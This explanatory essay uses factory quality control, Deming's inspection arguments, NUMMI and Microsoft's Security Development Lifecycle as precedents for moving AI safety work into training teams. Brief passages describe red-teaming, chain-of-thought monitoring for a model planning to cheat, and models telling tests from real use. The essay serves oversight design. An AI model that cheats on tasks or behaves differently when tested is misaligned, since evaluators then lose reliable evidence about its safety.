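# Security and quality engineering as precedents for moving AI safety work into model training teams

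## What moves when specialist work passes to ordinary teams

Companies that make complicated products can assign work on properties such as quality, security and safety to a separate specialist group or to the people who build the product. During the twentieth century, many manufacturers shifted quality control from inspection departments towards production workers. Software companies began a similar shift with security in the early 2000s, and some later did the same with testing. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now doing this with safety, and some methods that safety researchers developed have become ordinary steps in training a model.

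The *line team* is the people who make the product, such as production workers in a factory, developers in a software company, or the staff who train the model at an AI company. A *specialist team* is responsible for only one property of the product, as factory inspectors are for quality. *Absorption* happens when the line team takes on a specialist team's technique or duty. A *gate* is a check that a product must pass before release. However thorough a check is, it counts as a gate only if someone has the authority to stop the release based on its results.

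### Four things that can move separately

Slogans such as "quality is everyone's job" blur four things together. The first is the *technique*, meaning a method with its tools and know-how. The second is the *duty* to spend working hours applying it to each product when other tasks are waiting. The third is the *authority* to stop a release. The fourth is the *judgement* of whether the work succeeded, which takes evidence and somebody to read it.

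At Microsoft in the early 2000s, the four moved at different times, and two hardly moved at all. In December 2001 Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, who worked on security with the company's product teams, published *Writing Secure Code*. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that teams kept asking the same basic questions, and that he and LeBlanc wanted to answer them in print and save their own time for the hard problems. Any developer could then learn the technique from the book, but none was required to.

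The duty followed on 15 January 2002, when Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all full-time staff a memo, which The Register reprinted in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He told them that where new features competed with security, "we need to choose security", and that the company was training all its developers in secure coding. Gates named nobody who could hold back an insecure product.

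About a year later, Microsoft settled who had authority by introducing the Final Security Review, a check before release run by specialists independent of the developers. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) dates the introduction of these reviews to late 2002 and early 2003. Under later rules in *Phase 5*, Microsoft's guide to the release stage, a project cannot ship if its security advisor withholds approval, but the product team may appeal to higher management, which can overrule the advisor.

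Judgement also stayed mostly with the specialists. Lipner and Howard measured success by counting the security bulletins that Microsoft issued for a product after release. Their early counts favoured the new process, but they said it was too early to make conclusive claims. They had also helped to build the programme, which is a reason to want other evidence.

A traditional factory inspector, a Microsoft security reviewer after 2004 and an AI safety researcher who tests a model before launch hold quite different shares of the four:

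| | Factory inspector | Software security reviewer | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technique** | Comparing finished goods with a specification | Lists of likely attacks, code review and scanning tools; specialists teach them, developers use them | Attacking the model to find weak points; testing it for dangerous abilities |
| **Duty** | The inspector | Developers, with advice from the reviewer | The researcher for tests; the training team for safety steps within training |
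| **Authority** | The inspector, who sends bad goods back for rework or scrap | The reviewer, unless higher management overrules | Usually company leaders, who weigh the researcher's results |
| **Judgement** | The inspector, then customers | The reviewer, then outsiders who find vulnerabilities | The researcher, then users and outside testers |

Inspectors have nearly all the responsibility for quality, and production workers don't need to know how to check goods. Microsoft gave developers the daily security work and kept specialists to review products before release. The AI column is the least settled because arrangements differ among AI developers and change often.

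### From inspection departments to total quality management

Separate inspection predates the factory. Committees of the medieval guilds checked craftsmen's goods and marked the flawless ones, according to *The History of Quality* by the American Society for Quality (ASQ), the profession's association. In the late nineteenth century the American engineer Frederick Taylor gave the planning of factory work to specialised engineers and left everyone else to carry out the plans. Output rose but quality fell, so managers created inspection departments to catch bad goods before customers did. In 1924 Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised a chart that used production measurements to tell ordinary variation from a fault that someone should trace and fix, which allowed attention to shift from the finished goods to the process. The US armed forces spread the idea during the Second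 World War. They had begun by inspecting virtually every unit but could not find or keep enough competent inspectors, so they turned to checking samples and training suppliers in Shewhart's methods. *The History of Quality in Industry* (Kolb and Hoover, 2012) recounts that American managers mostly let these methods lapse after the war, while Japanese firms took them up. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming was lecturing in Japan by 1950, and his advice to "cease dependence on inspection", the third principle in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, became the movement's best-known demand. Competition from Japan brought the approach back to the United States in the 1980s as total quality management (TQM), a management programme that makes quality every employee's duty and relies on improving the process instead of sorting the output.

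Both of these histories are brief, and ASQ has an interest in showing that quality methods rescued industry. Kolb and Hoover credit the methods with much of Japan's recovery, but a country rebuilding after a war changes many things at once, and a narrative history cannot separate their effects. They also report that American business leaders came to regard TQM as little more than a fad through the 1990s.

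### From the Gates memo to DevSecOps

Microsoft first tried to secure Windows with something like an inspection department. The Secure Windows Initiative started with two or three people who were to review all the code in Windows and report the security bugs for others to fix. Steve Lipner, who took charge of the group in 2001, later called this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, and the group turned to training and to processes that product teams could apply themselves. Also in 2001, two worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves), Code Red and Nimda, struck Microsoft's products. After the Gates memo, the company stopped normal work in the Windows division for February and March 2002 to train staff and look for security flaws. Over 8,000 developers, program managers and testers took part, according to the notice for Lipner's talk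 *Practical Assurance*. From July 2004, Microsoft made security work a permanent requirement through the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory set of security tasks for each stage of development.

The SDL suited products that came out every two or three years. Cloud services can change several times a day, and a long review before each change would make that pace impossible. In 2012 Neil MacDonald and Cameron Haight, analysts at the advisory firm Gartner, introduced DevSecOps (development, security and operations), according to SC Media's *DevSecOps Needs Less Hype, More Adoption in 2018*. DevSecOps builds security checks into the automated pipeline that developers use to test and release software. The US standards agency NIST lists "shift left" among its characteristics, which means doing security work earlier in development and usually having developers do it. Microsoft now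 treats the SDL as continuous measurement throughout development, but new features and material changes still go through a final security and privacy review before release, according to its *Security development and operations overview*.

In both histories, a shortage of specialists drove much of the change. The armed forces ran out of inspectors, and a few reviewers could not read all of Windows. David Weston, who joined Microsoft to test Windows by attacking it and later ran operating-system security there, wrote in the company's anniversary collection that he had once assumed Microsoft should keep hiring security engineers until security improved. He concluded that there would never be enough of them. The shortage is a strong reason to move technique and duty to ordinary teams, because the hours they take grow in proportion to the size of the product. It is a much weaker reason to move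 authority, because a small team can refuse to sign off on a product without reading every line of its code.

### How a large AI model is made, and where safety work enters

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than from written instructions. In the first stage, pre-training, software has the network predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it will not reliably answer a question or decline a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions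 of US dollars.

Post-training comes next. In this stage the developer shapes the model's behaviour with examples, feedback and rewards, and many of the safety techniques enter here. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. People compare several answers that the model has given to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
2. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
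3. The reward model scores a great many new answers, and training adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

RLHF makes whatever raters prefer more common, whether that is a refusal to give a recipe for poison or a clear, well-organised explanation, so it is both a safety technique and a way of making a product people like. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that such methods help product development but do not guarantee safety, even alongside extensive testing. Training teams therefore had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF whether or not it made models safe, and its spread is weak evidence that a technique without that benefit would spread as well. The pull towards commercial uses is probably growing, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent capability gains to post-training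 and to extra computation when the model is used.

Other safety techniques check the model more than they shape it. In *red-teaming*, testers play the attacker and try to make the model produce what it should refuse, for example by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The training team can turn successful attacks into new training examples, so red-teaming also helps shape the model. *Dangerous-capability evaluations* measure what the model could do if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results can change how a model is released. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

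*Chain-of-thought monitoring* relies on recent models writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. A person, or more often another model, checks this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. Developers can run the monitor during training, in tests before launch or on live use.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to trace than flaws in software. A security reviewer who finds a flaw can usually point to the code that causes it. The inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, so a tester who finds a bad answer often cannot say which part of the training produced it or where else the problem will turn up.

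### Why the answer may differ for each of the four

AI developers that move safety work into their training teams have to decide which of technique, duty, authority and judgement should move with it. The factory and software cases help with that decision only if the four are considered separately, because reasons for moving one may count against moving another.

How easily a technique passes to ordinary teams depends a lot on how well specialists can package it. Some security protections became a few settings in the compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into something a machine can run, so ordinary developers got the benefit without learning how the attacks worked. Teaching penetration testing, which means attacking one's own product to find holes, went badly by comparison. Lipner counts the attempt to train Windows staff in it among Microsoft's biggest mistakes, since most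 developers "won't be good at it". RLHF looks more like the compiler settings once a company has the software and the raters, while designing a test for an ability that no model has yet shown looks more like penetration testing.

Managers can order a line team to take on a new duty, but the team still has the same hours and schedule. The new work competes with whatever the team's bosses already reward. At Microsoft, Gates had to tell his staff which should take priority.

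Moving authority creates a plainer conflict of interest, because a team that wants to launch its model would hold the veto over its own launch. A gate at the end does find problems when they are hardest to fix, and Lipner and Howard thought that a final review that turned up many bugs meant earlier work had failed. But that is a reason to do more before the gate, and they kept the gate. Organisation charts are a poor guide to who holds the veto, because a change in who reports to whom may or may not change who can stop a launch. Chen (2026), for example, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive over both research and safety teams would replace OpenAI's head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a claim, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic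 risks.

Judgement depends on whether evidence of failure reaches anyone outside the line team. Factories hear from customers, and software companies hear from outsiders who find vulnerabilities. AI developers get such reports too, but they want to identify the gravest risks before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, whereas a steel bolt measures the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. And if the training team adjusts a model until it passes the safety researchers' tests, a pass may show only that the adjustment worked on those tests.

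## Deming's case against inspection departments

An inspector can reject a bad part, but the part alone rarely shows whether a worker made a mistake or the company bought poor steel. Deming thought finding the cause mattered more than rejecting the part, because the cause determines who has to act. His case against inspection departments rests on Walter Shewhart's control chart, a tool for telling the two kinds of cause apart.

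### Shewhart's chart and two kinds of cause

Items from the same process always differ a little. To make a control chart, someone measures the output at intervals, for example the share of defective items each day, and plots the results in order around their average. Two more lines, usually three standard deviations above and below the average, mark the range that ordinary variation almost never leaves (the standard deviation measures how widely results spread). If each point covers n items and the average share of defective items is p, the lines lie at:

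p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A point outside the lines on a control chart signals that something unusual may have happened. Shewhart called the source of such a point an assignable cause and attributed the variation between the lines to chance causes. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) renamed them special and common causes and tied each to the people who could deal with it. A special cause affects one worker or machine, and the worker can usually find and fix it. Common causes, such as poor light, unsuitable raw material or a machine that doesn't suit the job, affect everyone on the line. Only management can remove them, because workers don't choose the supplier or the lighting.

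Deming charted a week's defect rates for 20 workers doing the same operation. All of them fell inside the control limits, around an average of 2%. If each worker had made 500 items, the limits would be about 0.1% and 3.9%, so a worker with 5 defective items and a worker with 17 would both be inside them. A manager might praise the first and reprimand the second, though chance alone produces differences of that size. Deming concluded that these workers had given the job all they had to offer, and that management could either find and reduce the common causes of defects or accept the 2% rate.

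Blaming the workers could also make things worse. Deming argued that a conscientious worker who hears only that 3% of last week's holes were off centre will keep adjusting his work without knowing whether it needs adjusting, and the adjustments will add errors. In another plant, one skilled worker stencilled the figures onto instrument dials for the output of 100 others. The manager insisted that she could have made every spoiled dial correctly. But her weekly count of defects was stable, which meant that she could not improve by trying harder at the same operation, and the manager could only accept the rate or redesign the work.

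In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming estimated that 94% of troubles belong to the system and 6% to special causes (The Deming Institute reproduces the passage). These figures were his impression from experience, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, making production workers responsible for quality without changing anything else addresses only a small part of the problem. For the same reason, Deming told managers in one of his fourteen points to drop slogans and "zero defects" targets for the workforce.

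### Why he wanted companies to stop depending on inspection

In his third point, Deming tells managers to stop depending on inspection and build quality into the product. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) argues that inspection comes too late, since a finished item is already good or bad when the inspector picks it up. Inspection is also expensive, because the company pays to make the bad item, find it and repair it. Repairs are unpopular work, so the pile of items waiting for them grows until production runs short of parts and uses them unrepaired. Routine inspection is also unreliable, because inspectors get bored and tired, and they disagree with one another until somebody brings their own work under statistical control.

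Inspection also lets people rely on someone else. One inspector told Deming about a critical part that needed five inspectors' signatures. He checked the part only if he was the first to sign. Otherwise he assumed that the first person had checked it, and signed. A printing firm had every proof read eleven times and still sent out work full of errors, because each reader counted on the other ten. Deming concluded that two full rounds of inspection are usually less reliable than one. Both examples are anecdotes, and Deming heard the second from a friend whom the printing firm had asked for help. They show how divided responsibility can fail, but not how often it does.

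Deming regarded checking small samples to keep a control chart as professional work. He objected to departments that collected results nobody could use. At one plant, a highly paid quality control department recorded how many defective items each operator produced in a month but not the operator's total output, so no one could calculate a defect rate. Mulligan's *W. Edwards Deming's 14 Points for the Transformation of Management* lists, among Deming's obstacles to quality, the belief that the quality control department takes care of all quality problems.

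### The all-or-none rule

A factory can chart its own lines and still receive bad parts from a supplier, which is one reason why, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, companies went on sampling incoming goods after they had adopted Shewhart's methods. Deming worked out when checking bought parts is worth the money. His rule applies to a company that fits a part into a product and tests every finished product before it leaves. It uses three numbers:

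- p is the share of incoming parts that are defective.
- k1 is the cost of inspecting one part.
- k2 is the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that fails because it contains a defective part.

Whenever a defective part turns up, the company also needs a good one to replace it. If the spare parts have the same defect rate, finding a good one takes 1/(1 − p) inspections on average, at a cost of k = k1/(1 − p). The average cost per part is then:

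- Inspect everything: k1 + pk
- Inspect nothing: p(k2 + k) = pk2 + pk

The replacement cost pk appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. Inspecting everything is cheaper when k1 is less than pk2, or equivalently when p is greater than k1/k2. Below that break-even rate, inspecting nothing is cheaper.

Checking only some of the parts never costs less than the cheaper of checking all of them or checking none. If the company checks a fraction f of the parts, the cost per part is fk1 + (1 − f)pk2 + pk. This is linear in f, so the lowest cost is always at f = 0 or f = 1. The company also cannot use a sample to decide what to do with the remaining parts. When p is stable, defects occur at random, so the number in a sample carries no information about the number in the rest of the delivery. Deming expected readers to find this hard to believe and set an exercise to prove it.

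Take a part that costs $1 to inspect and $200 to put right later. The break-even rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. For 10,000 parts, leaving out the replacements, the costs are:

| Defect rate | Defective parts | Inspect nothing | Inspect half | Inspect everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| 2% | 200 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

Replacements add about $10 to every figure in the first row and about $204 to every figure in the second.

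SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's own cases, one in which inspecting every item wasted money and one in which it was worth the cost. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to repair in the finished set. The break-even rate was therefore 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. By testing every circuit, the company wasted nearly $18 on each set, which held 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store did best to check them all.

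### What the rule assumes, and Deming's exceptions

The company has to know p, and p has to be stable, though a stable p can be high. The company needs a control chart of the incoming parts to establish both p and its stability, so even a company that inspects nothing under the rule looks at some deliveries to see whether the supplier's process has changed.

When the defect rate swings unpredictably between deliveries, which Deming called a state of chaos, a sample does become informative, because a bad delivery will probably yield a bad sample. For this case he recommended rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral thesis. The company inspects every part if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, and no parts if k2 is less than 10 times k1. In between, it inspects 200 parts from each delivery, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and otherwise inspects every part. The $1 and $200 example falls in this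 middle range. A delivery with 0.1% defective parts would pass about 82% of the time, and one with 2% would pass less than 2% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the company tests the finished product and that a defective part always makes the product fail. A company that "inspects nothing" therefore skips inspecting its parts but still tests the final product. Without that final test, defects would reach customers, and k2 would have to include the resulting loss of business. Deming thought that this loss could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the break-even formula "logically unimpeachable" but makes the same complaint about its denominator, since damage to a company's reputation is hard to quantify.

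The break-even defect rate falls as failures become more costly. If a check costs $1 and a failure costs $1 million, the break-even rate is one in a million. As k2 grows without limit, the rate falls to zero, and any chance of a defect justifies checking every item. The rule therefore doesn't justify dropping inspection where a single failure would be catastrophic. People who know neither p nor k2 cannot use the rule, and AI developers may be in that position.

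Deming accepted that some work needs full inspection because mistakes in it are "inevitable but intolerable" (quoted in Baudin, 2012, *Deming's Point 3 of 14*). His examples were complex integrated circuits and the calculations and paperwork of banks and insurance companies. A chip engineer missed this exception in Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?* and took Deming to be telling the semiconductor industry to stop testing and build everything perfectly. The engineer replied that when his industry makes good amplifier chips, perhaps 80% to 93% of them pass the first test. Deming's rule supports the engineer's conclusion, because with at least 7% of chips failing, testing all of them saves money unless a test costs more than about a fourteenth of the damage a bad chip does.

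The chip example also shows a gap in Deming's argument. Baudin points out that *Out of the Crisis* does not distinguish inspection by people from testing by machines. People get bored and rely on the next person's signature, but a properly calibrated machine gives consistent results if somebody has programmed it to test the right things.

Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until full inspection no longer saved money. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology, applied Deming's inspection rule to several manufacturing cases. Full inspection saved money where the rule called for it, but in several of those cases the process did not improve enough over a long period, and inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

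### The andon cord

Deming described workers who could read a chart and correct their own mistakes but were helpless against bad parts from earlier in the line. Toyota gave its workers a way to act on such parts too. An andon cord runs along the assembly line within reach of each worker, who pulls it to call a team leader when there is a problem. If they cannot fix the problem before the car leaves that workstation, the line stops.

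The cord came to General Motors (GM) through NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota that began making cars in 1984 in Fremont, California, where GM had closed its own factory in 1982. *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* reports that a quality control department at the old Fremont plant checked the cars after production, and that the most important rule was never to stop the line. At NUMMI, which Toyota ran, workers had to stop the line when they found a quality problem. NUMMI described pulling the cord as part of each team member's responsibility for correcting problems.

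Here workers on the line gained authority along with duty, without the conflict of interest that arises when a team approves its own product. A worker can pull a cord to halt production but cannot approve a bad car for sale. An unnecessary pull wastes some production time, while a missed fault goes on to the next workstation and becomes more expensive to fix. Stopping the line also makes the fault an immediate problem for managers, the people who can deal with common causes.

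### How strong the evidence from NUMMI is

The old Fremont plant set aside 12% of its space for repairing faulty cars, and NUMMI used 7%. In 1986 John Krafcik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared productivity at both plants, at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Kaizen Institute (2016) repeats the researchers' impressions of Takaoka and Framingham. Takaoka's narrow aisles were almost empty, and practically every worker in sight was adding value to a car. Framingham had crowds of support workers, and GM believed in keeping extra space for large stocks of parts and for cars that needed repair.

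Krafcik's comparison grew into a survey of 70 plants in 16 countries. MacDuffie and Pil (2012), in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, explain how the researchers tried to make the plants comparable. To measure hours per car, the researchers counted support and salaried staff as well as assembly workers, left out tasks that only some plants do, such as pressing body panels, and adjusted for car size, optional equipment and absenteeism. To measure defects, they used a survey of owners three months after purchase and counted only faults that an assembly plant controls, such as leaks, rattles and poor paint.

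The survey kept plant names confidential, so its published results are averages. In 1989–90, Japanese-owned plants in Japan averaged 16.8 hours per car, compared with 24.9 for American-owned plants in North America and 35.3 for European-owned plants in Europe. The slowest plant in Japan took 25.9 hours, more than the American average. By 1993 the gap within North America was small. Japanese-run plants there averaged 18.2 hours and 0.56 defects per car, and the three big American companies' plants averaged 20 hours and 0.61 defects.

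MacDuffie and Pil reply to critics that measurement errors of 10% or 20% would not close the regional gaps of 1989–90. That is a good reason to think the gaps were real, but it does not show that moving responsibility for quality to the line caused them. NUMMI changed many things at once. Daily absenteeism at GM's Fremont plant had run as high as 25%, according to AME, an association of manufacturers. NUMMI staff spent an average of 35 hours with each potential recruit, whereas Fremont had sometimes hired temporary workers from a bar across the street. NUMMI also built a car that Toyota had designed, and MacDuffie and Pil say they had no good measure of how easy a design is to assemble. The American companies had nearly caught up by 1993 without adopting the teamwork of the Japanese-run plants, which suggests that who did the checking was only part of the explanation. NUMMI does show that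 an American factory could let every worker stop the line and still compete on both hours and defects.

### Feigenbaum's warning

Armand Feigenbaum, an American engineer, was another early advocate of making quality the responsibility of every department. According to *TQM*, an overview of the main writers on quality, he extended this responsibility beyond production to marketing, research, finance and purchasing. But he warned that because quality is everybody's job, it may become nobody's. According to Peoria Magazine, people usually quote only the first half of that message.

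The eleven proofreaders illustrate the same danger. Deming used their story to argue against layers of inspectors, but it applies equally to a company that makes a thousand production workers responsible for quality. Feigenbaum's remedy was to support the shared duty with a management function that specialised in quality and had the attention of senior management. He also wanted companies to add up what poor quality cost them, and estimated that correcting mistakes could take up 20% to 40% of a factory's capacity. Companies with high failure costs tended to hire more inspectors, and he advised them to spend the money on prevention instead. A production worker cannot easily make that case, because the costs of one mistake may fall on several departments. Someone has to add them up, and Feigenbaum gave that job to specialists.

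Deming's plan relied on specialists too. Thousands of workers and foremen had learned to use simple charts in courses lasting a few days, but Deming did not believe such a course could train someone to run a quality programme. He wanted companies to make the best use of the few skilled statisticians they could find.

### What quality departments kept and lost

Deming's 1971 list of uses for statistical methods includes much of the work that remained for specialists. They would audit inspection by rechecking small samples of the inspectors' work, because an unreliable inspector who rejects good parts demoralises the people who made them. They would help suppliers find out whether their defects came from special or common causes. They would also keep measuring instruments accurate and write specifications that two factories could interpret in the same way. Specialists were also needed to teach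 production workers to use the charts and to measure how much of the trouble managers were responsible for.

Inspection departments mainly lost the routine work of sorting good items from bad. In a reply to a reader of his 2012 article, Baudin wrote that all the major car and car-parts companies made this change in the 1980s and that aerospace followed. Inspections continued, he said, but their main purpose shifted from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it.

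His later article explains why there was less sorting to do. Some car-parts suppliers now deliver only three defective parts per million. Baudin calculates that a daily delivery of 1,000 such parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects, and that inspecting 260 of them raises the chance to only 99.7%. He recommends building simple gauges and error-proofing devices into the production process, where they can check every part without extra labour. Specialists still have work when a defect appears, since one bad part is strong evidence that something has changed at the supplier. The factory should then report the problem to the supplier and inspect every part until it is confident again.

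A reader of that article suggested that quality departments would resist, because sampling probably makes up most of their work. In factories run like NUMMI, they also lost their special authority to decide when something was wrong, since any worker could stop the line. Final inspection survived even so, and Baudin observed in 2012 that the best car makers still tested every engine before assembly and had people check the paint.

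## How Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle divided the work

Microsoft first assigned the few members of the Secure Windows Initiative (SWI) to review all of Windows, and this approach failed. Lipner (2010), in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, recalls that Microsoft gave the task to three program managers, who at Microsoft plan and coordinate a product but do not usually write its code. Michael Howard, who helped form the team, described it differently at the time, in *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (2000), as a central group that advised many products and improved their processes. He later said in Microsoft's anniversary collection that this close work with individual teams went well but "simply wasn't scalable".

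### From one bad line of code to a compulsory process

The Code Red worm of July 2001 exploited a mistake in a single line of Microsoft's web server software, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). The line allowed a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. By choosing the excess data carefully, an attacker can make the computer run their own instructions. The faulty code ran by default, so customers were at risk even if they didn't use the feature.

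That October, the team building the .NET Framework, a set of ready-made components for programmers, asked Howard to look at some security bugs it had found. The team was worried enough to stop development, train everybody in security and search for more bugs. Lipner's group proposed doing the same for Windows Server 2003, which was then in development. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that nobody ever said yes or no, and then the company was suddenly shutting down Windows development.

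Lipner told CODE Magazine that his group had drawn up the plan in December, before Gates sent his memo in January 2002. The group built a database to ensure that an individual developer signed off every file in Windows, and in the last week of January about four people trained all 8,500 contributors. Lipner estimated in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) that those employees then did 1,400 to 1,500 person-years of work in two months. Three reviewers would have needed more than 450 years to do the same work. A finance executive put the cost at about $100 million, which Lipner thought was probably too low.

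Lipner remembers the first of these "security pushes" as chaotic. The trainers were barely ahead of the developers, and their methods for predicting attacks were "immature and pretty awful". The push also came late in the project, when it was easier to fix code than to change the design. The results were still good enough for Lipner's group to ask the company's leaders in 2004 to make security work permanent. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, agreed before the meeting was due to end.

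From July 2004, the SDL applied to software that handles sensitive information, connects to a network or is used by organisations. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that this was about 90% of what Microsoft shipped. The exemptions included games for very young children.

### The six stages

Developers needed training before they could do any of this. Lipner and Howard found that even graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about encryption than about buffer overflows. Microsoft required security training every year, and Howard's team tracked whether each group had met the requirement, up to the vice presidents.

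At the requirements stage, the product team must include security goals in its plans and ask the central security team for a security advisor, whom Microsoft staff called a "security buddy". The advisor reviews the plans and tells the team which security milestones it must meet, depending on the product's size, complexity and risk. The advisor stays with the product until release and warns its managers if the security work falls behind.

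In the design stage, developers carry out *threat modelling*, which the SWI team ranked as the most important part of the SDL. For each component of the product, developers list the assets an attacker might want and the interfaces through which an attacker could reach them. They then estimate how likely each threat is to do harm and choose countermeasures.

Suppose a component displays pictures that arrive by email. The assets include the user's other files, and the interface is the picture file, which a stranger can create. One threat is a malformed picture that triggers a buffer overflow. The developers might deny the component access to the user's files and mark the code that reads pictures for careful review and heavy testing later.

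Developers also record the product's *attack surface*, the parts that an attacker can reach, and switch off features that few customers need. At this stage the central team mainly teaches and advises. Microsoft later released a threat-modelling tool that guides users through the analysis, and in his 2010 slides Lipner presents it as a way for any software architect to do work that had previously needed an expert.

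During implementation, developers follow coding standards that replace risky ways of handling text and memory with safer ones. They use *static analysis* tools, which read the code without running it and flag patterns that often cause vulnerabilities. They also use *fuzzing*, which feeds a program malformed inputs to see whether any make it fail. Each file format and network protocol needs its own fuzzing tool, but fuzzing can find errors that static analysis misses. The threat models help developers decide which formats to fuzz first. Because no tool catches everything, developers must also review code by hand. The central team decides which checks are compulsory and answers questions through the advisors.

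Compulsory code review is hard to verify. In eWeek's *New Security Rules to Raise Windows*, Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, asked what it means when a developer says he did a security code review. The 2002 database of signed-off files had the same weakness, since it could show who was responsible for a file but not how carefully that person had read it.

Verification starts when the product has all its features and outside users are trying it. Developers hold another security push, in which they review and test both the new code and the code carried over from earlier versions. The timing was originally accidental, because Windows Server 2003 had reached this stage in early 2002, but Microsoft kept it because the push could then cover both kinds of code. The central team supplied the training and advice.

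The central team conducts the Final Security Review at the release stage, two to six months before the software is complete. The product team fills in a questionnaire, gives an interview and provides the people and information the reviewers need. The reviewers re-examine bugs that were first classed as security problems and later downgraded, which matters because a team with a deadline has a reason to downgrade them. They also check whether newly reported attacks on similar software would work. For a major release, they try to break into the software, sometimes with outside contractors.

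Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", because it also gave top management a picture of how well the product would withstand attack. Products still had to pass it, and the findings from Windows Server 2003's review led to significant changes in which features were on by default.

The last stage, servicing, begins after release. The product team must be ready to fix vulnerabilities that outsiders report, and the central team investigates their causes. Some reports may need only a fix, but others may lead Microsoft to update a scanning tool or review a whole subsystem. By 2010 the company was adding what it learned to the next revision of the SDL.

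### What the central team was for

By 2005 SWI had become the central security team for all of Microsoft. Lipner and Howard give it six responsibilities:

1. Develop and maintain the SDL, including deciding which parts are mandatory.
2. Develop and deliver security training for engineers.
3. Provide security advisors, who guide product teams and review their work.
4. Supply expert answers on a broad range of security topics.
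5. Carry out Final Security Reviews.
6. Investigate vulnerabilities that people report after release, and find their root causes.

Most of these jobs help developers do security work themselves. Lipner and Howard wanted the security team to stay small compared with the engineering workforce, so that responsibility and resources for security would remain with the product teams. Advisors were supposed to help a product team solve its problems, not solve them for it. Feigenbaum recommended a similar arrangement for factories.

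Lipner and Howard argued that developers could not take over all the security work. Most did not yet have the skills, and even competent developers needed to keep up as attacks changed. Someone outside the product team also had to conduct the Final Security Review. Lipner and Howard preferred an in-house team to consultants because advisors needed frequent contact with developers and access to sensitive information. They called such a group "critical" to the SDL's success, but both had worked in or run Microsoft's, and they had no comparison with a company that tried the same process without one.

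### Penetration testing as a measure of readiness

In 2002, Microsoft tried and failed to turn its developers into penetration testers. Lipner and Howard concluded more broadly that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". They considered threat modelling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing much more thorough at preventing or removing bugs. They kept penetration testing in the final review to help judge whether the software was ready to release.

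If testers find twelve serious holes in a product in two weeks, there are probably many more that they had no time to find, and developers who fix only those twelve will ship the rest. A final test that finds many holes means that earlier stages failed, so Lipner and Howard's rule was that the team should go back and redo the work that should have caught them. It might need to review a component again or improve its members' training. Deming used the same reasoning to argue against relying on factory inspection.

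The rule works only if the testers are good, since a weak tester also finds very little. It is also hard to follow, because the team learns close to its deadline that it must redo earlier work. Microsoft scheduled the review months before completion, which left some time for rework, and the central team had no launch date of its own to meet.

### What the bulletin counts show

The security bulletins by which Microsoft judged the SDL are notices that it publishes about vulnerabilities in its products. Windows Server 2003 was its first operating system built with large parts of the process, so Lipner and Howard compared it with Windows 2000, which had none. For the database SQL Server 2000 and the email server Exchange 2000, they compared equal periods before and after a service pack, a bundle of fixes that followed a security push. Naraine reports the first-year figures for Windows, and the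 other counts come from figures that Microsoft published in early 2004:

| Product | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First year on sale | 62 | 24 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 (critical or important only) | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months each side of the service pack | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months each side of the service pack | 7 | 1 |

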